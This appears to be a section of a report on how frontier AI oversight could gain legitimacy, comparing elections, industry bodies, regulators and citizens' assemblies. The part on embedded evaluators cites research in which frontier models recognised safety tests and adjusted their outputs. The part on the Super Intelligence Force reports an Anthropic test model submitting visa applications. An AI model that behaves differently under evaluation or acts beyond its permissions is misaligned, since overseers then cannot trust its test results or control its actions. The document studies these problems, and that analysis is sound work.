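### Whether the Parliament created a European public

Turnout in European Parliament elections fell throughout the 30 years from 1979 to 2009, while the Parliament gained power. In 1979 it could do little more than give opinions on most laws. By the end of 2009 it shared the power to make most of them with national governments. If Habermas was right that common institutions help to create a public, Europeans should have paid more attention to the Parliament as its power grew.

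Turnout is a rough measure of public attention, and part of its decline has causes other than falling attention. The political scientist Mark Franklin argued in 2001 that much of the decline came from changes in which countries were voting. Compulsory voting covered a smaller share of the electorate as the Union grew, and countries lost the extra interest that a first European election brings. These changes help explain why turnout fell, but they are not evidence that a European public was forming.

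The rise in 2019 is better evidence for Habermas. It followed a decade in which Europeans argued over bailouts for indebted states, the distribution of refugees and Britain's departure. These were visible decisions by common institutions, and people in different countries knew they were arguing about the same thing. Many argued in national newspapers and as national taxpayers, which fits Habermas's idea of linked national debates better than Grimm's expectation that public opinion would stay within each state.

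A more deliberate attempt to attract voters did not work as well. In 2014 the main European parties each named a candidate for president of the Commission, so that the election would help choose an executive. Turnout still fell slightly. In 2019 the national governments passed over the parties' candidates and nominated Ursula von der Leyen instead.

The record suggests that institutions can provoke public debate by making visible, unpopular decisions, and that elections and formal powers alone are not enough to do so. An elected AI overseer might therefore attract little attention until it halted a popular model or failed to stop a harmful one. Until then, voters would have chosen its members mostly for reasons other than AI oversight.

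### ICANN's worldwide election

A group of companies, technical bodies and the US Department of Commerce set up ICANN in 1998 as a non-profit corporation in California. Its plans called for a board of 19, with nine directors representing internet users at large. In October 2000 it held a worldwide online election for five of the nine, one from each region. Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), by ten research teams from around the world, describes what happened.

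People who registered online received a letter with a personal identification number, which they had to enter on ICANN's website before they could vote. They then ranked up to seven candidates in their region. About 158,600 people applied, 76,183 activated their membership and 34,035 voted. Turnout was 45 per cent of eligible voters, but those who voted were a tiny fraction of the world's internet users.

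Registration became a contest between countries. In May 2000, ICANN published figures showing that Japan had far fewer members than the United States or Germany, and many people in Japan feared losing the country's only seat on the board. Business and government backed a registration campaign, and Yahoo! Japan linked to it from its front page. Many companies told their employees how to vote and for whom. Japanese registrations rose from 338 in late May to 38,931 by the end of July. China responded with a campaign that included a prize draw for a computer, and its registrations rose from 71 to 28,732 in one week.

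The Asia and Pacific region had 59 per cent of all applications. Africa had only 787, according to ICANN (2000). Masanobu Katoh, the candidate of the Japanese government and several large companies, won the Asia and Pacific seat with 78 per cent of the vote. This was only 13,913 votes in a region with 60 per cent of the world's population.

Candidates without the support of ICANN's nominating committee needed endorsements from 2 per cent of the region's active members, so each new Japanese member raised the number a candidate from a small country had to collect. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 endorsements, just over 2 per cent of 38,246, but ICANN kept him off the ballot because it had set the minimum at 768. The study could not establish why ICANN chose that figure. Organisers of the Japanese campaign said afterwards that they had checked the rules and found nothing that prohibited what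 they did.

Elsewhere, voters had more of a choice. North Americans chose Karl Auerbach, who, InternetNews' *ICANN Names Names* reports, had accused ICANN's management of colluding with special interests. Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for a German hackers' association. The Carter Center (2000), which observes elections around the world, criticised technical failures that may have stopped thousands of people from registering. It still judged the elections “reasonably free, open, and competitive” and found no sign of deliberate manipulation.

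The lack of a common debate contributed to voting along national lines. European newspapers mostly covered candidates from their own countries, and key documents were in English. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study names an underdeveloped public sphere as one reason for the nationalist voting in Asia, although it was referring mainly to weak civic groups within countries. ICANN also gave its new members nowhere to discuss the issues together. A multilingual forum and a cap on the number of endorsements a candidate needed would have reduced the problem without any change in the world's media.

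The election also drew some public attention, as Habermas would expect, and started several national debates of very different sizes. According to the study, hardly anyone in Europe had heard of ICANN before the spring of 2000. By the following year it was well known in Germany, but British and Scandinavian newspapers showed little interest.

The Carter Center notes that ICANN received far more votes than the 10,000 to 20,000 it had expected at most, so low turnout did not end the experiment. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), Stuart Lynn, who then ran the organisation, argued that its mission included no mandate “to innovate new institutions of global democracy”. He wanted governments to nominate part of the board because he thought ICANN needed their support to do its job. A board committee rejected the seats for governments, as Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal*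 reports, but ICANN did not hold another worldwide vote. The elected directors held five of the 19 board seats and could not prevent the end of worldwide voting.

John Palfrey (2004), in *The End of the Experiment*, puts more of the blame on ICANN itself. He argues that its structure was so obscure that few people could work out how to contribute, and that public participation seems to have affected few important decisions. He also thinks its narrow technical work did not suit mass involvement. *The Virtues of Deliberative Policymaking*, a reply to an earlier study by Palfrey and his co-authors, objects that the study examined only ICANN's online comment forums, a small part of the organization, and that nobody could reasonably expect a small technical coordinator to build a global democracy. Both sides doubt that the subject could hold the interest of a worldwide electorate. Frontier AI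 has more obvious consequences for ordinary people than domain names did, so lack of public interest would probably be less of a problem for an AI overseer.

ICANN still has a board seat for ordinary users, but internet users at large had no vote when ICANN filled it in February 2026. The 15 members of an advisory committee took part in the final choice among four candidates, according to NicNames (2026).

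### Facebook's user votes

Facebook introduced user votes on its rules in 2009 and held three in total. According to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), a proposed change went to a vote if it attracted more than 7,000 substantive comments. The result bound the company only if more than 30 per cent of active users took part, and was otherwise advisory.

| Vote | Users | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
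| April 2009 | about 200 million | 0.32% | About 75% chose the new terms, and Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | about 900 million | 0.04% | Facebook treated the result as advice |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | under 0.1% | 88% wanted to keep the old policies, and Facebook replaced them |

The first result counted only because Facebook chose to waive the turnout threshold, as the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reports. Users had approved what the company wanted to do. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that Facebook's lawyer, Ted Ullyot, promised a lower threshold for future votes. The threshold was still 30 per cent in 2012. The IT Pro article also quotes researchers who dismissed the vote as “democracy theatre”.

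Facebook's last user vote was partly about whether to keep user voting. Elliot Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reports that 589,141 of the 668,872 people who took part wanted to keep the existing policies. The vote would have needed about 450 times as many participants to bind Facebook. The company adopted the new policies, which ended user voting and allowed it to combine its data with data from Instagram, a photo-sharing service it had bought that year.

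Facebook said the system had encouraged “the quantity of comments over their quality”, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). This is a fair criticism of a trigger based on the number of comments, but the company could have changed the trigger and kept the vote. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that a 30 per cent threshold and a one-week voting period were hard to meet, as eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports.

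A missing public sphere explains little of this. All the voters used the same platform, and Facebook emailed more than a billion of them about the last vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Those who voted largely agreed with one another. Most users had little reason to read two long legal documents when their vote would almost certainly not count, and the threshold made it easy for the company to ignore those who voted. Turnout was also tiny in 2009, when many users may not have known how few others would vote, so indifference to the subject probably mattered too.

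A threshold like this would be dangerous in an AI oversight body. If a worldwide vote on halting training runs bound a developer only when 30 per cent of its users took part, the developer could claim to have consulted everyone and still make the decision itself whenever turnout fell short.

### An elected board for OpenAI

In 2016 the New Yorker quoted Sam Altman's plan to let “wide swaths of the world” elect representatives to a new governance board for OpenAI. He added that without such a say, he would wonder why the people in charge got to decide what happened to him. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of OpenAI, set these words beside the company's 2024 announcement of a safety committee that included Altman.

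In November 2023, OpenAI's charter made its directors responsible for the interests of "humanity", but none of them had faced a public vote. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes a board of three company founders and three independent members. Four of the six dismissed Sam Altman that month, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

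Altman's idea would have avoided Facebook's main mistake if the elected board had real power over the company, because people have more reason to vote for directors who can stop a model than to choose between two privacy policies. The same power would also give governments, investors and rival companies more reason to organise votes, and the Japanese campaign shows how few votes could be enough. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study also found that without a worldwide system of identification, an online election could do little to stop people registering twice. Altman later co-founded a company that scans people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different person. If the election used that system, a company connected to Altman would control the electoral roll for the board meant to supervise him.

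The electorate would also be hard to justify. OpenAI could most easily identify its own users, but they are the people most likely to want its next model, and many people the model might harm would have no account. A board for one company could halt only that company's training runs while its competitors continued.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they could not make the decision last because they depended on employees who could leave. They had also barely explained their reasons. Directors elected by millions of voters, with a duty to report to them, might have held out longer. But a worldwide electorate cannot replace a company's engineers, so an elected board would still need a state willing to enforce its decisions.

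### A parliamentary assembly at the United Nations

An assembly at the United Nations would not tie the electorate to one company. An international campaign has called for one since 2007, and the European Parliament has supported the idea several times. Under the campaign's plan, national parliaments would first send some of their members to an advisory body, which could later be directly elected and gain greater powers. The General Assembly could set up such a body under its existing right to create subsidiary organs, without amending the UN Charter, but it has not done so.

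The plan follows the history of the European Parliament, whose members were delegates from national parliaments until 1979. Starting with delegates would avoid the cost of a world election and the risk of a tiny turnout. But people in Ghana, for example, would influence the assembly only through national elections fought on other issues, and citizens of states without free elections would lack even that influence.

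Direct elections would require a rule for dividing seats among countries. If seats were allocated by population, China and India would together have more than a third of them, and China does not let opposition parties compete. Giving small countries extra seats, as the European Union does, would protect them but make votes less equal. European states accepted this inequality after they had already agreed to be democracies and to obey a common court, neither of which the United Nations requires of its members.

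The proposed world assembly's limited power is currently a greater obstacle than the lack of a shared debate. It would advise the UN General Assembly, which cannot itself bind a frontier AI developer, and the United States and China have little reason to give the new assembly authority over their companies. The lack of a shared debate would be a serious problem if the assembly could halt training runs.

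An advisory assembly could still be useful if it had a narrower task than making law. Its members could question national regulators and developers about the effects of their decisions abroad, and ask them to publish their answers. That would give people in Ghana a forum where someone had to explain why a regulator in London had halted a model or let it through. The regulator's authority to decide would still come from British voters.

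## Oversight by experts, industry and law without elections

Central banks set interest rates and medicines regulators take drugs off the market, although nobody votes for the people who run them. Few people would want a national debate before a regulator withdrew a drug that was damaging patients' livers. If competence, fair procedure and good results can make an overseer legitimate, oversight of frontier AI may not need cross-border elections or the shared public debate it lacks.

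### Majone's case for independent regulators

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone developed this view in the 1990s, mainly to explain the European Union's authority. He argued that voters sometimes get more of what they want when elected politicians cannot interfere in a decision. For example, a government may promise low inflation and then push for lower interest rates before an election. Businesses and workers who expect this raise prices and wages in advance, so inflation rises even before rates are cut. The promise is more credible if the government hands control of interest rates to a central bank that it cannot instruct.

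The same problem could arise with training runs. Suppose a government promises to stop any run that fails a safety test. When the first one fails, the developer will point to the jobs and investment at stake, and a minister facing an election may give way. Developers who expect this have less reason to spend money on safety. A regulator whose head serves a fixed term could keep the promise more easily.

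For Majone, an independent agency's legitimacy also depends on how it is created and held to account. An elected legislature creates the agency through a statute that defines its goals and powers, and elected officials appoint its leaders. The agency follows set procedures and gives reasons for its decisions, which courts can review. His theory therefore relies mostly on output and throughput legitimacy, but still requires some input from voters at the start. It offers little support to a body that companies set up for themselves.

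He also thought such expert agencies should decide only on policies that can leave everyone better off, and that policies taking from some people to benefit others need the approval of an elected majority. The political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix objected in 2006 that many policies have both kinds of effect, so an agency with a technical task still creates winners and losers.

### The acceptable level of risk

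Majone's case for delegating to unelected experts does not cover decisions about catastrophic risk. Experts might agree that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills ten million people, and that it would speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so a regulator that only compared expected lives lost and saved would let training continue. Another regulator might halt it because a society may never recover from such a disaster, or because the victims did not agree to the risk. Better science could correct the figures but would not settle which regulator is right. The patients and the potential victims may also live in different countries, which would make the decision redistributive in Majone's sense.

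Unelected regulators have sometimes set limits of this kind. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a document on the levels of risk it considered tolerable, which it revised in 1992 after public comment. The regulator decided that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from a large industrial plant. This is a good precedent for Majone's side, because an expert body made a value judgement openly and people could dispute it.

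Nuclear engineers, however, could use decades of operating records to estimate whether a plant met the limit. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, and experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Majone's theory thus gives a regulator good grounds for deciding whether a model exceeds a limit, but weaker grounds for choosing the limit. The regulator that British MPs proposed in November 2026 would follow this division, and ministers would answer to Parliament for the limits.

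### The planned Standards Authority and FINRA

Most of the American oversight bodies that took shape in 2026 lack the statute that Majone's theory requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are modelling their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

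The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator of this type. The companies wanted federal oversight at first, but the White House told them to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved, and the partnership stalled. By late September, the companies planned to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

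Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account of the authority's tasks. It would support outside organisations that test models before release, set qualifications for auditors, and define what the developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. The working group disagreed about whether the authority should also test models itself. Some favoured this because they thought the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had too few resources to test them thoroughly.

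The working group reportedly considered former officials of both the Trump and Biden administrations for chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Few people understand frontier models well enough for this work, and many of them have ties to a developer.

FINRA is also a private organisation funded by fees from the firms it regulates, so industry money does not by itself rule out serious oversight. Its authority comes from the law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join. A firm that FINRA expels therefore generally loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. It also inspects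 FINRA and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to court.

American courts have treated this supervision as essential. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably did not allow a private body to put a company out of business without government review.

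Supervision also affects whether competitors may lawfully make rules together. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to an outside broker without telling him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court rejected an antitrust claim over the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. If the Standards Authority told its members to delay a model, a customer or rival could claim that competitors had agreed to restrict supply, and the members could not point to a public agency that had approved the rule.

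The number of members also affects how easily a body can discipline them. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can lose one without much harm. A body founded by three developers would struggle to punish any of them, because a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and take much of the body's funding and standing with it.

The best argument for the Standards Authority is that it could start work long before Congress passed a law. Self-regulation by American brokers also began on a weak legal basis. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the industry's first code in 1935, and Congress provided a new one three years later. Common standards for auditors would be useful to a future regulator even if companies wrote them. But legislators might see a working industry body as a reason to do nothing.

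Government supervision can also fail. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, the largest known, before he confessed in 2008. Madoff had earlier held senior posts in the brokers' association that became FINRA.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. Outside testers have often received a model shortly before release and had little time to examine it. An embedded evaluator could follow a training run, read internal test results and talk to the staff. This could reduce the secrecy that keeps the public from judging a halt order, provided the evaluator is allowed to publish important findings.

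Evaluators inside a company may also see behaviour that formal tests miss. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their outputs. Someone who watches a model do ordinary work in the company has a better chance of noticing that it behaves differently during tests. But Rost warns that even full access to a model and its training logs may not reveal what it will do after release.

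Because the pledges are voluntary, each developer can decide whom to admit and when to end the arrangement. Independent funding would help only partly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to examine unreleased models. An evaluator who found a serious danger could warn the company's leaders and perhaps resign, but could not stop the run.

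Government examiners have worked inside large American banks for years. They answer to a public agency and have a legal right to see the banks' records. Even so, when the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve at its request in 2009, he found that its staff often deferred to the banks they supervised. AI evaluators who share an office with developers and depend on them for access would face at least as much pressure to defer.

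### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on people whom the companies choose. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the single-page document's four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and are meant to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
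3. An external auditor assesses the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

This arrangement could improve safety because directors would learn of problems that managers might prefer to hide. But the reports go only to the company's directors, so voters and legislators would still depend on what the company chose to publish.

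At a meeting on 3 December 2026, CNA reports, the six signatories committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditor is due a month earlier, so it may start work before the standards exist.

Financial auditing shows how such arrangements can fail. Companies have long paid the accountants who check their books, and Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before its collapse in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board, under the SEC's supervision, that inspects the auditors of public companies. Companies still pay their auditors, but auditors now risk a penalty for being too lenient. The Accord has no equivalent, although Crowell & Moring notes that California has passed laws setting up a process to validate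 AI auditors.

The Accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which exposes them to the antitrust problem that SEC supervision helps solve for brokers. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force has a closer link to voters than the companies' own oversight bodies, because an elected president created it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He led the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how a public agency supervises a private regulator. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and two other senior officials, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor.

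The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

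Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections, and Michael began work on a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The warning was not based on a general legal duty to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require developers to notify the government.

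The officials do have powers through their other posts. Ferguson's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can investigate companies, and the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June showed that the executive can act forcefully without a new AI statute. This makes the task force more powerful than its charter suggests, but also harder to hold accountable. A developer could contest a commission order in court, but it would have no decision to appeal if the four senior officials pressured it informally.

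Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a related criticism, saying the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. The president can dissolve the task force at any time, and it sends its findings to him and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will also consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, but consulting them does not oblige it to follow their views.

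Government and industry also draw on the same small group of people. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice is an external participant in the task force, and the companies reportedly shortlisted her to chair the Standards Authority.

The table compares these arrangements with FINRA.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its member firms and its own board | Brokers, who must belong | FINRA and the SEC | Fines and expulsion, subject to appeal |
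| Standards Authority (planned) | The companies that set it up | Probably its members | Undecided, and it may test models itself | Only what its members accept |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer decides whom to admit | Depends on the agreement | Evaluators, within the access they get | Nothing |
| Accord auditors and board committees | Each company | Each company | Company staff, the auditor and directors | What the company's board allows |
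| Super Intelligence Force | The president | The federal government | Officials, from companies' reports | Little itself, though its members' agencies have powers |

Only FINRA has both a legal power to punish firms and a public body, the SEC, that can overrule it. Frontier AI developers have copied the industry's role in this arrangement, but so far no public body fills the SEC's role.

### Thin and thick legality

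Better procedures could make all these bodies look more trustworthy. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines how much that would do for sociological legitimacy, people's belief that a power is rightly exercised. He distinguishes thin legality, where officials consistently apply public, stable rules, from thick legality, where a political community has also written the rules and can challenge how officials use them.

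Thin legality can make policies seem somewhat more legitimate even without democracy. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which respondents in China saw policies as more legitimate when they had a legal form. This held even for online censorship, and without any mention of rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect.

This suggests that a published rulebook and consistent decisions would probably win the Standards Authority some acceptance. But if legal form makes people more willing to accept censorship, their acceptance is poor evidence that a body has the right to decide. Abiri adds that companies can display policies and review boards that change little in practice, and that people who notice this may trust them less.

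He offers three principles for getting closer to thick legality:

- **Integration** means making important rules in places that people already recognise as having authority. A legislature could pass them, or a public regulator could supervise an industry code.
- **Familiarity** means explaining rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use. An overseer would publish a plain-language rulebook, keep its terms stable, and record what it changed and why.
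- **Contestation** means giving people a real second look at a decision. An impartial reviewer would have access to the evidence, a published deadline and the power to provide a remedy.

For a halt order, these principles would require a statute authorizing it, a short public explanation in the statute's terms, and a quick appeal to someone who could examine the developer's test results. The principle of integration is harder to satisfy where people distrust existing institutions. Many Americans trust neither party on AI, so a rule from Congress might not gain as much recognition as Abiri expects.

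### Public constitutional AI

Abiri's main example of thick legality is public constitutional AI, which adapts a training method that Anthropic calls constitutional AI. In Anthropic's method, the company writes a list of principles, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to them, and further training rewards answers that fit the principles better. In Abiri's version, a political community would write the principles.

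A legislature or regulator would adopt the principles in public and publish its reasons. The text would set out the model's purposes, the uses it must refuse, how it should balance competing values, and who may make exceptions. Developers would translate the text into instructions and training, and auditors would compare the model's behaviour with it. Amendments would also follow public procedures. Abiri would let representative groups of citizens contribute, as long as the institution had to accept their proposals or explain why it did not.

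He doubts that one constitution could win recognition everywhere. He thinks people regard rules as legitimate when familiar institutions make them and justify them in familiar ways, and both vary between countries. For example, some publics strongly trust expert agencies, while others expect courts to settle such matters. He therefore suggests that national or municipal bodies write a basic set of rules for models with global reach, and that other places add their own.

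Local additions could work well for a model's answers, since a developer can give the model different instructions for users in Germany and India. They could not settle whether the model should exist, because a developer trains the underlying model once and a halt in one country stops it for everybody. Public constitutional AI would give people more say over how a model behaves than over whether someone may train it, the decision that matters most for catastrophic risk.

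### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known private attempt to gain legitimacy by imitating a court, and Abiri uses it to test how much legitimacy good procedure can provide. The board began taking cases in 2020 and reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to remove posts or leave them up. Meta selected the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose other members, and put $130 million into a trust so that it could not simply stop paying them. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on general policy.

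The board has shown independence. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely and asked the board to review the decision. The board upheld the suspension but criticised Facebook for imposing a penalty that was not in its rules, and gave it six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Without the board, the company might never have had to explain its decision in such detail.

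The same case also showed how much the board depended on Meta. The board asked 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven of them at all, including one about how the platform's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States. The board later criticised Meta for making these changes hastily, but it could not stop the company from changing the rules that the board used to judge posts.

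In Abiri's terms, the board does well on familiarity, because it publishes reasoned decisions that look like a court's. It offers some contestation, although Meta limits what the board can examine. It fails on integration, because no political community gave Meta or the board authority over public speech. Abiri concludes that such a body can help legitimise how a company uses its power, but cannot justify the company having that power.

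A well-run Standards Authority would have the same weakness, with more at stake. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but an overseer may be unable to reverse the effects of a dangerous model. Private oversight can still be better than none, since the Oversight Board corrected some of Meta's decisions.

### A comparison of six arrangements

In a more systematic comparison published in April 2026, Rost rates six arrangements on six dimensions, using four grades from "strong" to "failing". He defines legitimacy as giving the people bound by decisions reasons they could reasonably accept. Non-domination means affected people can challenge and override decisions. Corrigibility means someone outside can correct or stop the AI system, and resilience means the arrangement keeps working under stress. The other two dimensions are accountability and subsidiarity (deciding matters at the lowest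 level that can handle them).

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
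| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. He explains that the first two require people to understand what an AI system is doing, which becomes harder as systems grow more capable. A regulator can still order a shutdown without that understanding.

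Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and resilience in three, so changing a single rating could remove the difference. The result for non-domination is clearer, with five cases strained or failing. Rost designed the framework, chose the cases and made every rating himself, and he presents the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. He also acknowledges that the most capable systems in his sample have the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether the strain comes from the systems' capability or from the weak institutions. The sample includes nuclear inspections only because people often propose them as a model for AI.

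Of the individual cases, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, is the closest to Majone's ideal and has the fewest "strained" ratings. It works under a statute, reviews evidence before a product reaches patients, and can order recalls. The EU AI Act has a stronger democratic mandate, but Rost still rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because private standards organisations turn political terms such as "fairness" into technical requirements. An elected parliament can therefore lose control of what a rule means after passing it.

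The FDA's practice of approving changes in advance might transfer to frontier AI. A manufacturer can get approval for a defined range of changes to a device, and needs a new review only if it goes beyond them. Rost suggests that frontier developers could similarly set out capability thresholds and tests beforehand, with an outside regulator stepping in when a model crosses a threshold. Developers' own safety policies already contain such thresholds, but the developers enforce them and can rewrite them. A regulator could fix that weakness by taking over enforcement, but it would still need tests that a model could not recognise and manipulate.

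## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

Experts can judge whether a model exceeds a risk limit, but somebody has to choose the limit, and candidates for parliament rarely campaign on it. Some political theorists would put that question to a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to study an issue, deliberate and report. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, a method called sortition, and many courts still find jurors this way. Assembly members don't need donors or a party because they never stand for election. They also have more reason than most voters to learn about a subject, since each casts one of at most a few hundred votes.

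### From invitation to official response

Suppose a government asks an assembly of 100 people when a regulator should be able to halt a training run. Organisers usually take six steps:

1. They invite a large number of people at random. In 2024, Taiwan's government wanted advice on fraudulent online advertisements made with AI, so it sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, according to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister.
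2. They hold a stratified lottery among the people who accept. They divide the volunteers by characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, then draw enough people from each group to match the population. Taiwan's organisers chose 447 people.
3. They brief the members. Specialists, companies and campaigners present evidence, and the members question them.
4. Facilitators lead discussions in small groups and try to make sure that everyone speaks. Members in Taiwan met in groups of ten and had to convince the other nine before an idea went any further.
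5. The members write recommendations and vote on them.
6. The government responds, ideally by a set date, and gives reasons for anything it rejects.

The briefing gives organisers a good deal of influence, because members who start with little knowledge depend on the witnesses they hear. Unless a law gave the assembly access to developers' test results, secrecy would limit its members almost as much as it limits newspaper readers.

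The official response is often the weakest step. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate “without filter”. He rejected three of its 149 proposals straight away, and his government weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

### Who gets a seat

An assembly is supposed to resemble the population, but a small sample can easily miss a small group. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the whole world, the chance of missing a group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Such a group would have more than 80 million people, about the population of Germany. Ghana has roughly 0.4 per cent of the world's population, so the chance of drawing no one from Ghana would be about 67 per cent.

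Tripling the assembly to 300 people would cut the risk for the larger group to about 5 per cent. Organisers can also reserve seats, but 100 seats are too few for one person from each of the world's nearly 200 countries. Past assemblies have usually had tens or hundreds of people, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a “representativeness deficit”. It expects software to make much larger assemblies possible.

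Chance can also affect the result even when every large group has a seat. Suppose 55 per cent of the world's people would support a strict limit on training runs after studying the question. In about 13 per cent of random assemblies of 100, most members would still come from the side that would oppose it. A parliament's majority can also differ from the country's, but people can vote it out later.

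These calculations assume that everyone invited accepts, but few people do. Tang recalls that “thousands volunteered” out of the 200,000 people who were texted in Taiwan, which implies that only a few per cent accepted. The stratified lottery corrects for differences that organisers can measure. For example, if 600 of 1,000 volunteers have degrees but only 30 per cent of the population does, the organisers can give graduates 30 of the 100 seats. Each graduate volunteer then has a 5 per cent chance of selection, and each non-graduate volunteer has a 17.5 per cent chance.

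Quotas for education or age don't correct for attitudes. If half the population worries about AI, and worried people accept the invitation twice as often as others, two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried. Even with the right number of graduates and pensioners, the assembly's members could still be far more worried about AI than the public. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, addressed this problem by asking volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and matching the answers to a national poll. An AI assembly could do the same, but it would need reliable polling in every country it drew members from.

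A worldwide lottery is possible. In 2021, the organisers of the Global Assembly on climate picked 100 points on a map of the world, with more points where more people live. Local organisations recruited people near each point, and a second lottery chose the final 100 members. They sent a declaration to the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had to reply to it.

### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

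The most ambitious plan for an assembly on frontier AI aims to slow the whole industry down. In September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Tang and the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the developers and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang 2026) starts from the problem that developers say they want to slow down but fear that their rivals won't. Governments have the same fear about each other. American companies and officials then use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

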